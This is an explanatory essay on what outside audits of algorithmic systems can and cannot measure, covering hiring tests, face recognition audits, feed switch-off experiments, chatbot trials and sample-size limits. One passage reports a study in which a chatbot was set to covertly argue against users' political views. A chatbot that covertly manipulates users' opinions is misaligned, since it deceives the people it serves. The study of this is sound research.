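# Harms that audits cannot measure: the limits of outside testing for algorithmic systems

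## What an algorithm audit is and what it needs to work

An algorithm audit is an independent test of an automated system against some expectation of how it should behave. Its purpose is to make someone answer for the result. Auditors have tested software that classifies faces, scores criminal defendants, screens job applicants and ranks products in online shops. New York City and the European Union, through its Digital Services Act, now require audits of some systems. Audits are good at catching unequal treatment that a tester can provoke and count, but bad at catching harms that build up over years, pass from one person to another, arise from many systems together or have no agreed measure.

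Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, wrote in October 2021 that "fixing the Facebook algorithm is a job I would never take on." Her Bloomberg Opinion column, which BusinessLIVE ran as *What should be done about Facebook’s algorithms?*, explains why. She usually starts an audit by listing the groups an algorithm affects. For an exam-grading system, those might be students, teachers and schools, plus subgroups by race, gender and income, and the list usually has no more than ten or twelve entries. She then designs statistical tests for unfair treatment of each group and suggests fixes. For Facebook's news feed, she wrote, the list would be endless and the audit would never be complete. She could not imagine an auditor in 2016 foreseeing how Facebook would become a tool for genocide in Myanmar.

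The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, later fairly cited the column as a refusal to audit Facebook. But O'Neil still supported measurement, and proposed that a regulator pick a few outcomes, such as self-harm among teenage girls, and order the company to supply the data for tracking them. By July 2026, according to SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O’Neil* (2026), she was providing statistical evidence for lawsuits against large technology companies.

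Her objection was mostly about size, but size is only part of the problem. It matters more whether an audit's methods suit the harm being studied. A huge platform can be easy to audit if the question is narrow, and even a small system can cause harm that no test will detect.

### The parts of an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups. It defines an audit as any independent assessment that compares an identified target with stated expectations for the sake of accountability. The independence requirement excludes routine testing by the engineers who built a system, although a sufficiently separate team in the same company can carry out an audit. The need for an identified target excludes studies of hypothetical models that researchers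 trained to make a point. A widely used open-source program may stand in for a commercial one, as in an audit of Proctorio, an exam-monitoring product, that tested the open-source software underneath it. The accountability requirement excludes papers on fairness in the abstract, because nobody might have to answer for their findings.

Most audits have four stages. First, the auditor looks for a harm, deciding which system to examine, whom it may hurt and how. Complaints from those people can help identify the harm. ORCAA advises anyone drawing up an audit policy to list sentences that begin "It would be a problem if", each about someone with a stake in the system. Second, the auditor chooses a standard, which can be as loose as a published set of AI principles or as tight as a numerical threshold. Third, the auditor tests the system against that standard. Finally, the auditor reports the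 result to the company, a regulator or the public and presses for a change.

Academic auditors put most of their effort into testing the system. Birhane and colleagues argue that whether anything changes afterwards depends more on whom auditors choose to audit, which harm they examine and what they demand. Only 14 percent of the abstracts in the largest category they reviewed, audits of products, models and algorithms, contained the word "accountability".

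What an auditor can see also depends on its relationship to the company or agency that runs the system. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contract with that organization and external if it does not. A consultancy that a company hires is internal by this definition, as are the "independent auditors" of the Digital Services Act. Internal auditors can examine code and data and talk to staff, often before release, but the client may decide what they examine. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired O'Neil's firm to audit it. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) reports that HireVue did not let the audit cover its most controversial features, including facial analysis. HireVue later stopped analyzing faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

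Companies that volunteer for audits are also a skewed sample. O'Neil told the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, in the interview *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, that her clients tend to have thoughtful algorithms, and that the destructive ones come from "companies who would never hire me to audit them." Even many clean internal audits are therefore weak evidence about the systems that companies didn't volunteer for auditing.

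External auditors choose their own targets and publish what they like, but they get less access, and companies sometimes retaliate against them. ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire, is an extreme case. A proper test would require gunshots in city streets. The company resisted a full audit, and Geiger and colleagues judge that outsiders could not safely or feasibly run one of their own.

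### From paired testers to simulated accounts

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the audit method to community surveys of the 1940s and stress that researchers often worked with the communities concerned. The classic form took shape after US civil rights laws banned racial discrimination in housing and employment. A landlord who turned away a Black applicant could say that the apartment had just been rented, so campaigners sent testers who differed in race but gave similar incomes and backgrounds, followed the same script and asked about the same kind of home. On average, the Black testers were refused more often and quoted higher rents.

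Researchers then replaced the actors with written applications. They mailed employers résumés of equal quality under different names and counted the replies. In the best-known of these experiments, white-sounding names drew about 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. In a paired study, researchers send both versions to each employer. In an unpaired study, they send each employer one version at random and compare averages across employers. Pairing removes differences between employers from the comparison, but two suspiciously similar applications can alert an employer to the test.

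In 2014 the communication scholar Christian Sandvig and three colleagues applied the idea to online platforms. They outlined five designs. The most obvious is to obtain the code and read it, but according to an account of the proposal on Social Science Space, this disappoints because the code is long and changes all the time. The other four are to question users, to send a platform scripted queries and collect the answers, to recruit volunteers, or to run simulated accounts, scripts that imitate users and that researchers often call "sock puppets". An auditor might create two simulated accounts that differ only in stated age, have both linger on the same videos, and record what the platform recommends to each.

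An audit that uses a script to collect video recommendations closely resembles the housing test, except that a refused apartment is itself the harm. Any harm from a list of recommended videos would come later, to a person who watches them, so the script can't detect it.

### A paired test, worked through

Suppose a retail chain uses software to screen job applications, and an external auditor suspects that the software marks down people with names common in one ethnic group. She writes 500 pairs of résumés with equal experience and schooling. She randomly assigns a name common in group A to one résumé in each pair and a name common in group B to the other. Then she submits all 1,000 and waits for callbacks.

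| | B gets a callback | B gets none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A gets a callback** | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| **A gets none** | 15 | 385 | 400 |
| **Total** | 70 | 430 | 500 |

Group A's callback rate is 100 out of 500, or 20 percent. Group B's is 70 out of 500, or 14 percent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 14/20 = 0.70.

The auditor needs a threshold to judge that figure. US employment practice uses the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Group B needed a rate of 16 percent, or 80 callbacks, but got only 70, so the software fails the test.

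To check whether the gap could be luck, the auditor can compare the résumés within each pair. In 440 pairs, both résumés got the same result, so those pairs give no information about the difference between the groups. In the other 60, only A got a callback 45 times and only B 15 times. If names made no difference, each of those 60 pairs would be a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would turn up in fewer than one audit in a thousand. An audit of 50 pairs with ten callbacks for A and seven for B would give the same ratio, 0.70, but little evidence of a real difference. If the differing pairs split five to two, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 45 percent of the time.

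The example combines two legal ideas that Vecchione, Barocas and Levy distinguish. Disparate treatment means treating similar people differently because of their group, and paired tests are designed to detect it. Disparate impact means that a rule neutral on its face produces unequal results. The four-fifths rule belongs to disparate impact, and employers ordinarily apply it to their real applicants. If the results for real applicants fail the rule, the employer may still have a defense, since the groups may differ in qualifications. According to the National Law Review, the Uniform Guidelines set out how employers can show that a procedure with an adverse impact is job-related. A paired test matches the applicants' qualifications, so the employer cannot use them to explain unequal results.

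A system can pass an audit that compares selection rates by race and by sex separately, yet still disadvantage a group defined by both. For example, four equally large groups of applicants might have selection rates of 20 percent for white men, 18 percent for white women, 18 percent for Black men and 15 percent for Black women. Men then average 19 percent and women 16.5 percent, a ratio of 0.87, and comparing white with Black applicants gives the same ratio. Both ratios pass the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, but Black women are selected at 0.75 times the rate for white men. Geiger and colleagues describe an audit of Pymetrics, a company that sells candidate-screening software, in which the auditors found no bias beyond the four-fifths threshold but did not examine such combinations of race and sex.

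Audits take their standards from institutions, which can withdraw them, and the four-fifths rule is losing its official backing. In July 2026 the federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own regulations. In December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, as the human resources association SHRM reported in *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Auditors can still compute the ratio, but the 80 percent threshold has less authority.

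### Five conditions

The callback test produced a usable result because it met five conditions: a named target, one party able to fix the fault, an agreed standard, an outcome visible during the test and a valid comparison. Each harm in the later sections fails to meet at least one of them.

The auditor knew whose software she was testing, which affects what an audit achieves as well as how it is done. Birhane and colleagues conclude that audits have more effect when they name a target and make specific demands, and they note that critics found the HireVue audit too general to support any particular demand. When many systems produce a harm together, there is no single target to name. If ten employers use similar screening tools and all ten reject the same woman, each tool may pass its own audit while she remains out of work.

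Her case also lacks a party able to fix the fault. The retail chain in the example could retrain its software or drop it. If one of her ten employers did the same, the other nine would still turn her away.

There was also a standard that both sides could apply. People may dispute the 80 percent figure, but anyone can check a result against it. Auditors have had trouble even with outcomes that courts record. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly labeled "high risk." An argument followed over which definition of fairness the program should meet, though everyone involved could say what a wrong prediction was. It is much less clear how to measure a loss of trust in elections, one of the outcomes on O'Neil's list for regulators,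 or how much would be too much. The AI Now Institute saw the same gap across the auditing industry, which was selling its services with no consensus on what risk and harm mean.

The outcome also appeared while the test was running, since a callback comes within weeks or not at all. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy observe that audit studies catch single episodes of discrimination but miss how disadvantage accumulates. This gap is wider online. A simulated account can log 300 dieting videos in a week, but it cannot show whether they would contribute to an eating disorder in a real user. Audits can also miss harms because they are rare. If a system does grave damage in one session out of 100,000, an auditor who runs 1,000 sessions has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a case.

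Last, the comparison was valid because every résumé was paired with a matching one, and what happened to one did not affect the other's chances. People are harder to separate. If someone sees a rumor in a feed and repeats it to a neighbor who never opened the app, a study that uses the neighbor as its unexposed comparison will understate the feed's effect. Systems can also change the records people use to judge them. For example, when software sends more police to a district, the police may record more crime there because more of them are present.

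These conditions can be met to different degrees. An auditor with enough money, time and access can come closer to meeting several of them, with larger samples or longer follow-up. Some of the harms discussed below are expensive but possible to audit, while others could not be audited even with unlimited resources.

### What audits have achieved

Audits can change products when the conditions hold. The standard example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an external audit of three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. It found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The target was specific, each mistake was immediately obvious, and few people would defend a gap that size. None of the companies contested the findings, and Microsoft and IBM publicly accepted them and promised improvements.

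Follow-up work suggests that the promises had some effect. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) ran a further audit on photographs of celebrities and compared each system's accuracy on lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. The difference was 0.25 percent for Microsoft and 0.50 percent for Amazon, which Raji and Buolamwini had audited in 2019. It was 19.10 percent for Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not covered. Companies seem to have fixed the faults that auditors had publicly measured, while a similar fault persisted in a competitor's product. Raji, Gebru and colleagues also warn that a company may tune its system to the audited task without improving it on related ones.

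*Gender Shades* also influenced politics. *Two-Face* (2021), a later audit of face recognition, counts IBM's decision to stop developing the technology among the positive effects of such studies. It is hard to say how much auditors influenced that decision, because IBM announced it in June 2020, during mass protests over police violence. Geiger and colleagues claim more cautiously that *Gender Shades* lent credibility to later calls for government agencies to stop using similar tools. It seems to have played a similar part in the moratoriums on facial recognition, which campaigners won with the help of an undisputed number from the audit.

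Other audits have had clearer effects. Birhane and colleagues found that, of all the groups they studied, journalists produced the most consequential audits, and they single out ProPublica and The Markup, a data-journalism newsroom. Journalists' investigations contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using one of its audience-selection tools for housing ads, and to the abolition of a liver-transplant algorithm that favored rich, urban patients. These cases are exceptions, and most academic audits have no clear effect at the time of publication. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which examined auditing in finance, health and environmental regulation, concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make algorithms accountable.

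The success of *Gender Shades* also drew an objection from critics of policing who shared its politics. They asked whether people in heavily watched neighborhoods benefit when police facial recognition becomes more accurate. Buolamwini and Gebru's project acknowledged in its FAQ that even flawless facial analysis can be abused. An accuracy test cannot settle whether the police should have the tool. Geiger and colleagues compare such a test to checking a coin for bias. Even a perfect check does not establish that a coin toss was a fair way to decide the matter.

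Birhane and colleagues, who are auditors themselves, write that "some societal impacts of AI are not amenable to audits." An auditor can evaluate only what somebody has anticipated and thought worth testing, and they name two serious but gradual harms that audits miss, the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. They see some promise in "ecosystem audits", which also examine how a system affects the people around it, for instance through workshops with families and front-line staff who live with a child-welfare algorithm. But for harms like these two, they expect that the case will have to rest on moral or rights-based arguments. They assert this more than they prove it, but the chilling effect supports their view. If someone avoids a demonstration because there may be cameras, an auditor has no misclassified face to count, and making the cameras more accurate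 only gives people more reason to stay away.

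## Effects that build up in users over time

An auditor who sends out résumés gets results within weeks. A product may take months or years to change someone's politics, loneliness or skill at work, and by then nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is how the same person would have turned out without the product. Researchers usually estimate this with a randomized experiment on real users, in which they switch a system off for a random group, leave it on for everyone else, and compare the two groups later. When effects build up slowly and then last, the experiment can show no difference between the groups even though the system has changed everyone in both.

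### What a switch-off experiment measures

Suppose a survey scores users' hostility toward the other political party from 0 to 100 after they have spent two periods on a platform. Y(a,b) is a user's score, where a is the feed in the first period and b is the feed in the second. A value of 1 means an algorithmic feed, in which software chooses and orders the posts, and 0 means a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. So Y(1,0) is the score of a user who had the algorithmic feed and then the chronological one.

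When researchers arrive, most users have already had the algorithm for years, and nothing can change their a from 1 to 0. The researchers can randomize only b, so they estimate

Y(1,1) − Y(1,0).

The full effect of the algorithm is the difference between having it throughout and never having it:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0).

Adding and subtracting Y(1,0) shows how the two quantities are related:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] + [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)].

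The switch-off experiment misses Y(1,0) − Y(0,0). This term is persistence, the effect of past exposure that remains after the exposure stops.

Suppose users would score 40 if they had never had the algorithm, and the algorithm raises their score to 46. If they stay at 46 after losing it, then Y(0,0) = 40 and Y(1,0) = Y(1,1) = 46. Both groups in the experiment score 46, so the estimate is 0, while the full effect is 6. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 6.

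| Case | Y(0,0) | Y(1,0) | Y(1,1) | Switch-off estimate | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect disappears once the feed is off | 40 | 40 | 46 | 6 | 6 |
| Half the effect remains | 40 | 43 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| All of it remains | 40 | 46 | 46 | 0 | 6 |
| The algorithm never had an effect | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers who find a zero can't tell whether the effect lasted or never existed, because they never observe Y(0,0).

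Keeping the feed off for longer helps if the effect fades slowly, but not if it is permanent. Another approach is to switch the algorithm on for a random half of a group of people who have not been using it, which estimates Y(0,1) − Y(0,0). Such people are scarce on most platforms, and they may differ from those who do use the algorithm. The estimate also covers only the effect of exposure during the experiment.

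### Facebook, Instagram and X

The best-known switch-off experiment took place during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms, saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and saw less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, found no change in attitudes either. The Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, introduced the results by suggesting that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization."

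That may be true, but the null result does not establish it. The participants already used platforms with algorithmic feeds by default, so the result fits both bottom rows of the table.

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so researchers could change people's feeds without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov. At the start, 76 percent used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents, 85 percent of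 whom said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The percentages below come from that survey, except for the last row, which covers the 2,387 participants whose followed accounts the researchers could collect.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans stress | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
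| Calls the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved the three attitudes roughly 5 to 7 percentage points in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them by about 1 point or less, which could easily be chance. A small sample can't explain the missing effect, because the switch-off comparison had 3,759 people and the switch-on comparison only 1,206. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching on had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21), and switching off had an effect of 0.02. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.

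After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on also looked much like its long-standing users, as one would expect if the algorithm changes people fairly quickly and they then change little. It would be a mistake to subtract the "stayed chronological" column from the "stayed algorithmic" one to get the full effect, because nobody randomly assigned people to their original feeds. For example, users who had chosen the chronological feed were more often white and college-educated, and used X more for hard news.

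Gauthier and colleagues trace the lasting effect to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations, and it favored conservative posts. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off did not lead long-standing users to drop the accounts they followed.

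This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. That would have required giving chronological users the algorithm for seven weeks and then removing it, to measure Y(1,0). The persistence is instead an inference from two groups who had started on different feeds. Those who had opted out of the default might simply react more strongly to a change, perhaps because they care more about controlling what they see. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits, though they accept that unrecorded traits could still matter. Experiments in which people quit Facebook offer some indirect support. In 2018, quitting reduced political polarization, but it cut people off from the accounts they followed as well as from the algorithm.

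The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, the gap between their feelings toward their own party and toward the other. On the combined measure, both estimates were within 0.005 standard deviations of zero. Both outcomes may be hard to shift in seven weeks, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did change affective polarization by re-ranking posts that expressed partisan animosity. Their experiment shows what a reordered feed can do, while Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual feed.

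It is unclear how far the X result extends. The intervals for individual attitudes are wide, so the true effect on opinions about the Trump investigations could be under 1 point or over 10. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the movement. Experts consulted for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) praised the design but noted that the study covered active users in one country at a politically charged time. One of them, journalism professor Ramón Salaverría, pointed out that seven weeks is too short to show the effects of years of exposure. The result doesn't prove that Meta's algorithms changed anyone's politics, but it does show that finding no change after switching off a feed is weak evidence that the feed had no effect.

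### How long a trial has to run

Researchers studying chatbots can avoid part of this problem by giving a chatbot a behavior that no participant has encountered before, so that everyone starts from a known baseline. They still have to decide how long to run the trial, and the right length depends on how quickly the effect fades.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each week of use adds d points to a score, and a fraction r of the existing effect survives into the next week. After n weeks the total is

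d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r),

which eventually levels off at d/(1 − r). Let each week add 0.1 points. If half the effect survives each week, the total after eight weeks is 0.199 points, almost at its ceiling of 0.2. If 98 percent survives, the total after eight weeks is 0.75 points, but the ceiling is 5. An eight-week trial would then capture only 15 percent of the eventual effect, and it would take 114 weeks to reach 90 percent. After one week, both effects would be exactly 0.1 points. A short test can't distinguish an effect that will soon level off from one that will grow fiftyfold.

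The model is crude, because real people may get bored, argue back or stop using the product. But it shows that a trial has to measure how much of an effect lasts and whether repeated exposure adds to it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) looked for this kind of build-up. The researchers built a chatbot and had people use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. In the first, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

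Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. When the researchers treated one survey question as a hypothetical ballot measure, the covert effect came to about 1 percentage point and the open conversation's to about 21. Estimates of the covert effect from seven weekly surveys stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations, with no clear upward trend.

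Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the topic in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. But limited exposure doesn't explain everything, because people whose earlier chats offered the most chances to raise the topic had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, and they were no more persuaded.

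The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the past week. Participants' choice of topics determined which group they fell into, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either positive or balanced about it. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 (60 percent) remained three weeks later. So a chatbot's influence can last when people discuss a subject directly, but passing remarks in conversations about something else seem too weak for their effects to accumulate.

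This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could covertly change its users' views within a couple of months. But the study covered only one issue, which few people feel strongly about, and it used a deliberately restrained chatbot with users who knew they were in a study. A company could also train a model to persuade, rather than just instruct it to. Audits would help here, because covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders send the same prompts over time and look for a new political slant. Such an audit could catch the attempt, but measuring its effect would require an experiment on people.

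### Attachment and loneliness

Researchers can measure changes in political opinion by asking people about their views on the first and last days of a study. Emotional reliance on a chatbot is harder to measure this way because it barely exists on the first day, and a short test can get even the direction of change wrong.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the four weeks, users of all versions reported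 increasing sadness when their weekly conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the warmer versions. Their sense that the chatbot understood them declined. People became more attached to the chatbot while finding it less rewarding, and using it for four weeks brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

A one-session audit of the same chatbots would have found that people enjoyed the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues similarly warn that developers, who often train models on people's immediate preferences, may overestimate how much users will like a warm personality later. Still, most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it might reflect the approaching end of the study as much as steadily growing attachment.

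A larger trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, found signs of harm. The researchers asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov's Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), the trial included 12,365 people, and those assigned to chat rated the conversations as pleasant. They also became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressive feelings, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Someone who looked only at satisfaction ratings after each chat would have concluded that the chats were good for users. However, these participants confided in a chatbot because researchers asked them to, and people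 who seek one out for themselves may respond differently.

Both trials lasted about a month, which is typical. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial of the companion app Replika, notes that earlier similar studies had run for three to five weeks. Some studies are much shorter. *Tailored to you* (2026), which tested whether personalized chatbots change how people seek advice, describes its five-day study as longitudinal. Many people have used chatbots for years, and a month-long trial can provide only limited evidence of how such long use affects them.

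Longer studies are usually not randomized. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single-question measure. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later changes in connection. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell whether chatbot use caused loneliness or resulted from it, and in this study the apparent direction differed between the two measures.

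### Skills that fade

Studies of skill loss come closest to measuring the persistence term. Researchers let one group use AI, take it away, and then compare that group's performance with that of people who never had it. If Y now stands for performance and 1 for having AI help, the difference between the groups is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), which a switch-off experiment does not measure.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading task in which 85 people had AI help and 83 worked alone. On the last three problems, which everyone did without help, the AI group solved 76 percent and the other group 89 percent. The AI group also skipped more problems. Earlier experiments with mathematics showed similar drops. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the AI help probably caused the drop. But the experiment measured performance only right after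 the help ended, so it can't show whether people would have recovered a week later or what years of help would do.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. In this study, participants chose whether to get help, and weaker players may have been more likely to want it. Participants' scores while using AI also overstated how well they did afterwards on their own. An auditor who tests a person and an AI tool together may therefore correctly report that they do well, but the result won't show whether the person has become worse at working alone.

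The most discussed example from real work comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews an observational study of experienced doctors whose clinics introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. If the drop reflects lost skill, it is serious, and an audit of the AI's accuracy would miss it.

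Critics have reasonably objected that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection rates, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that it did not report how long they spent examining the bowel. Other measures, such as the number of adenomas per procedure, did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had really lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls the evidence contested, and that seems right. Hospitals could settle the question by randomly scheduling periods without AI and tracking the same doctors for several years, alongside a comparison group that never gets the tool, though such a group will be harder to find as the AI becomes standard.

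### Audits that run for months

Auditors can run longer audits by using automated accounts, which avoid the fatigue and dropout of human participants. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) proposes using simulated accounts to follow social media platforms for weeks or months. In its example, one set of accounts simulates teenagers aged 14 to 17 and another simulates adults aged 18 to 25 with the same interests. Each account browses for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditors count the personalized ads it receives. European law bans showing minors ads based on profiling, so the teenage accounts should receive significantly fewer.

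This is a sensible way to check that rule. A long audit could also show whether a platform keeps a promised fix in place or drops it after an inspection, and whether a feed drifts toward more extreme material as the platform collects more data about a user. These are all facts about what the platform shows people.

A simulated account has no opinions, friendships or health to change, however long it runs, so it can't supply the Y in Y(a,b). The results from X suggest that even its record of exposure would be incomplete, because much of the lasting effect there seems to have come from people's decisions about whom to follow. A script follows the accounts its programmer chooses, so the auditor would have to know in advance how real users respond. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that current simulations are artificial and cover only a small part of what users do. More lifelike scripts would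 produce better records of exposure, but any change of attitude they simulated would only be a prediction about people.

Exposure records don't stay accurate for long. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations, one more than three and a half years old. The earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced the feed most and that watching a video had a weaker effect, similar to liking it. In early 2025 watch time mattered most. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were now about 10 percent similar, compared with 35 percent in the older audit. Random variation is unlikely to explain the differences, because the results held up when Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their own tests within a short period. They couldn't tell how much of the change came from the algorithm and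 how much from new videos, partly because the earlier auditors had not released the videos their accounts saw.

Some conclusions also depended on the measure used. Accounts in different countries seemed to get very different videos under a strict measure of overlap, but fairly similar ones under a looser measure.

The replication took about nine person-months, although the process was meant to be automatic. One of the earlier teams had published incomplete code, and the other's link didn't work. During the study, TikTok changed its web pages and banned five of the accounts. It banned 15 more afterwards. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. When they requested the accounts' data under European privacy law, they found that most of the likes and follows made through the website were missing, so TikTok's system may never have taken them into account.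 An auditor who hadn't checked might have concluded that likes and follows have little influence.

Better funding and shared code would solve some of these problems, and a platform could exempt approved auditors from its bans. But no auditor can stop a platform from changing its system. X has changed its system since the 2023 experiment. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the code that X published in 2025 and found that the company had built its language model, Grok, into the moderation and ranking of posts. Someone who has used X for ten years has seen several different feeds. An auditor who starts recording today can document only the current one, not the earlier feeds that may already have shaped that person's views.

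## Small average effects and rare severe harms

A study can miss even an immediate harm if the harm is small for each person or affects very few people. Larger samples help with both problems, but auditors and universities often cannot recruit nearly enough people.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers run a switch-off experiment to test whether a platform lowers its users' mood. The two groups' average mood scores would differ slightly by chance even if the platform had no effect. Researchers therefore usually call a difference statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant difference when the effect is real, and researchers conventionally aim for 80 percent.

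Let n be the number of people in each group and σ the standard deviation of their scores. The difference between the two averages then has a typical random error, called its standard error, of σ√(2/n). A difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80 percent of studies to clear that bar, the true effect, δ, has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it, which makes 2.8 in all:

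δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n).

Solving for n gives

n ≈ 16σ²/δ².

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.02 takes about 40,000. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* points out that halving the effect quadruples the sample needed.

Researchers often design studies to detect much larger effects. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited 625 people, allowing for a fifth to drop out, and paid some of them to stop using AI. It was designed to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and its sample was large enough for that. But if 250 people finished in each group and the true effect were 0.06 standard deviations, the study would have about a 10 percent chance of detecting it.

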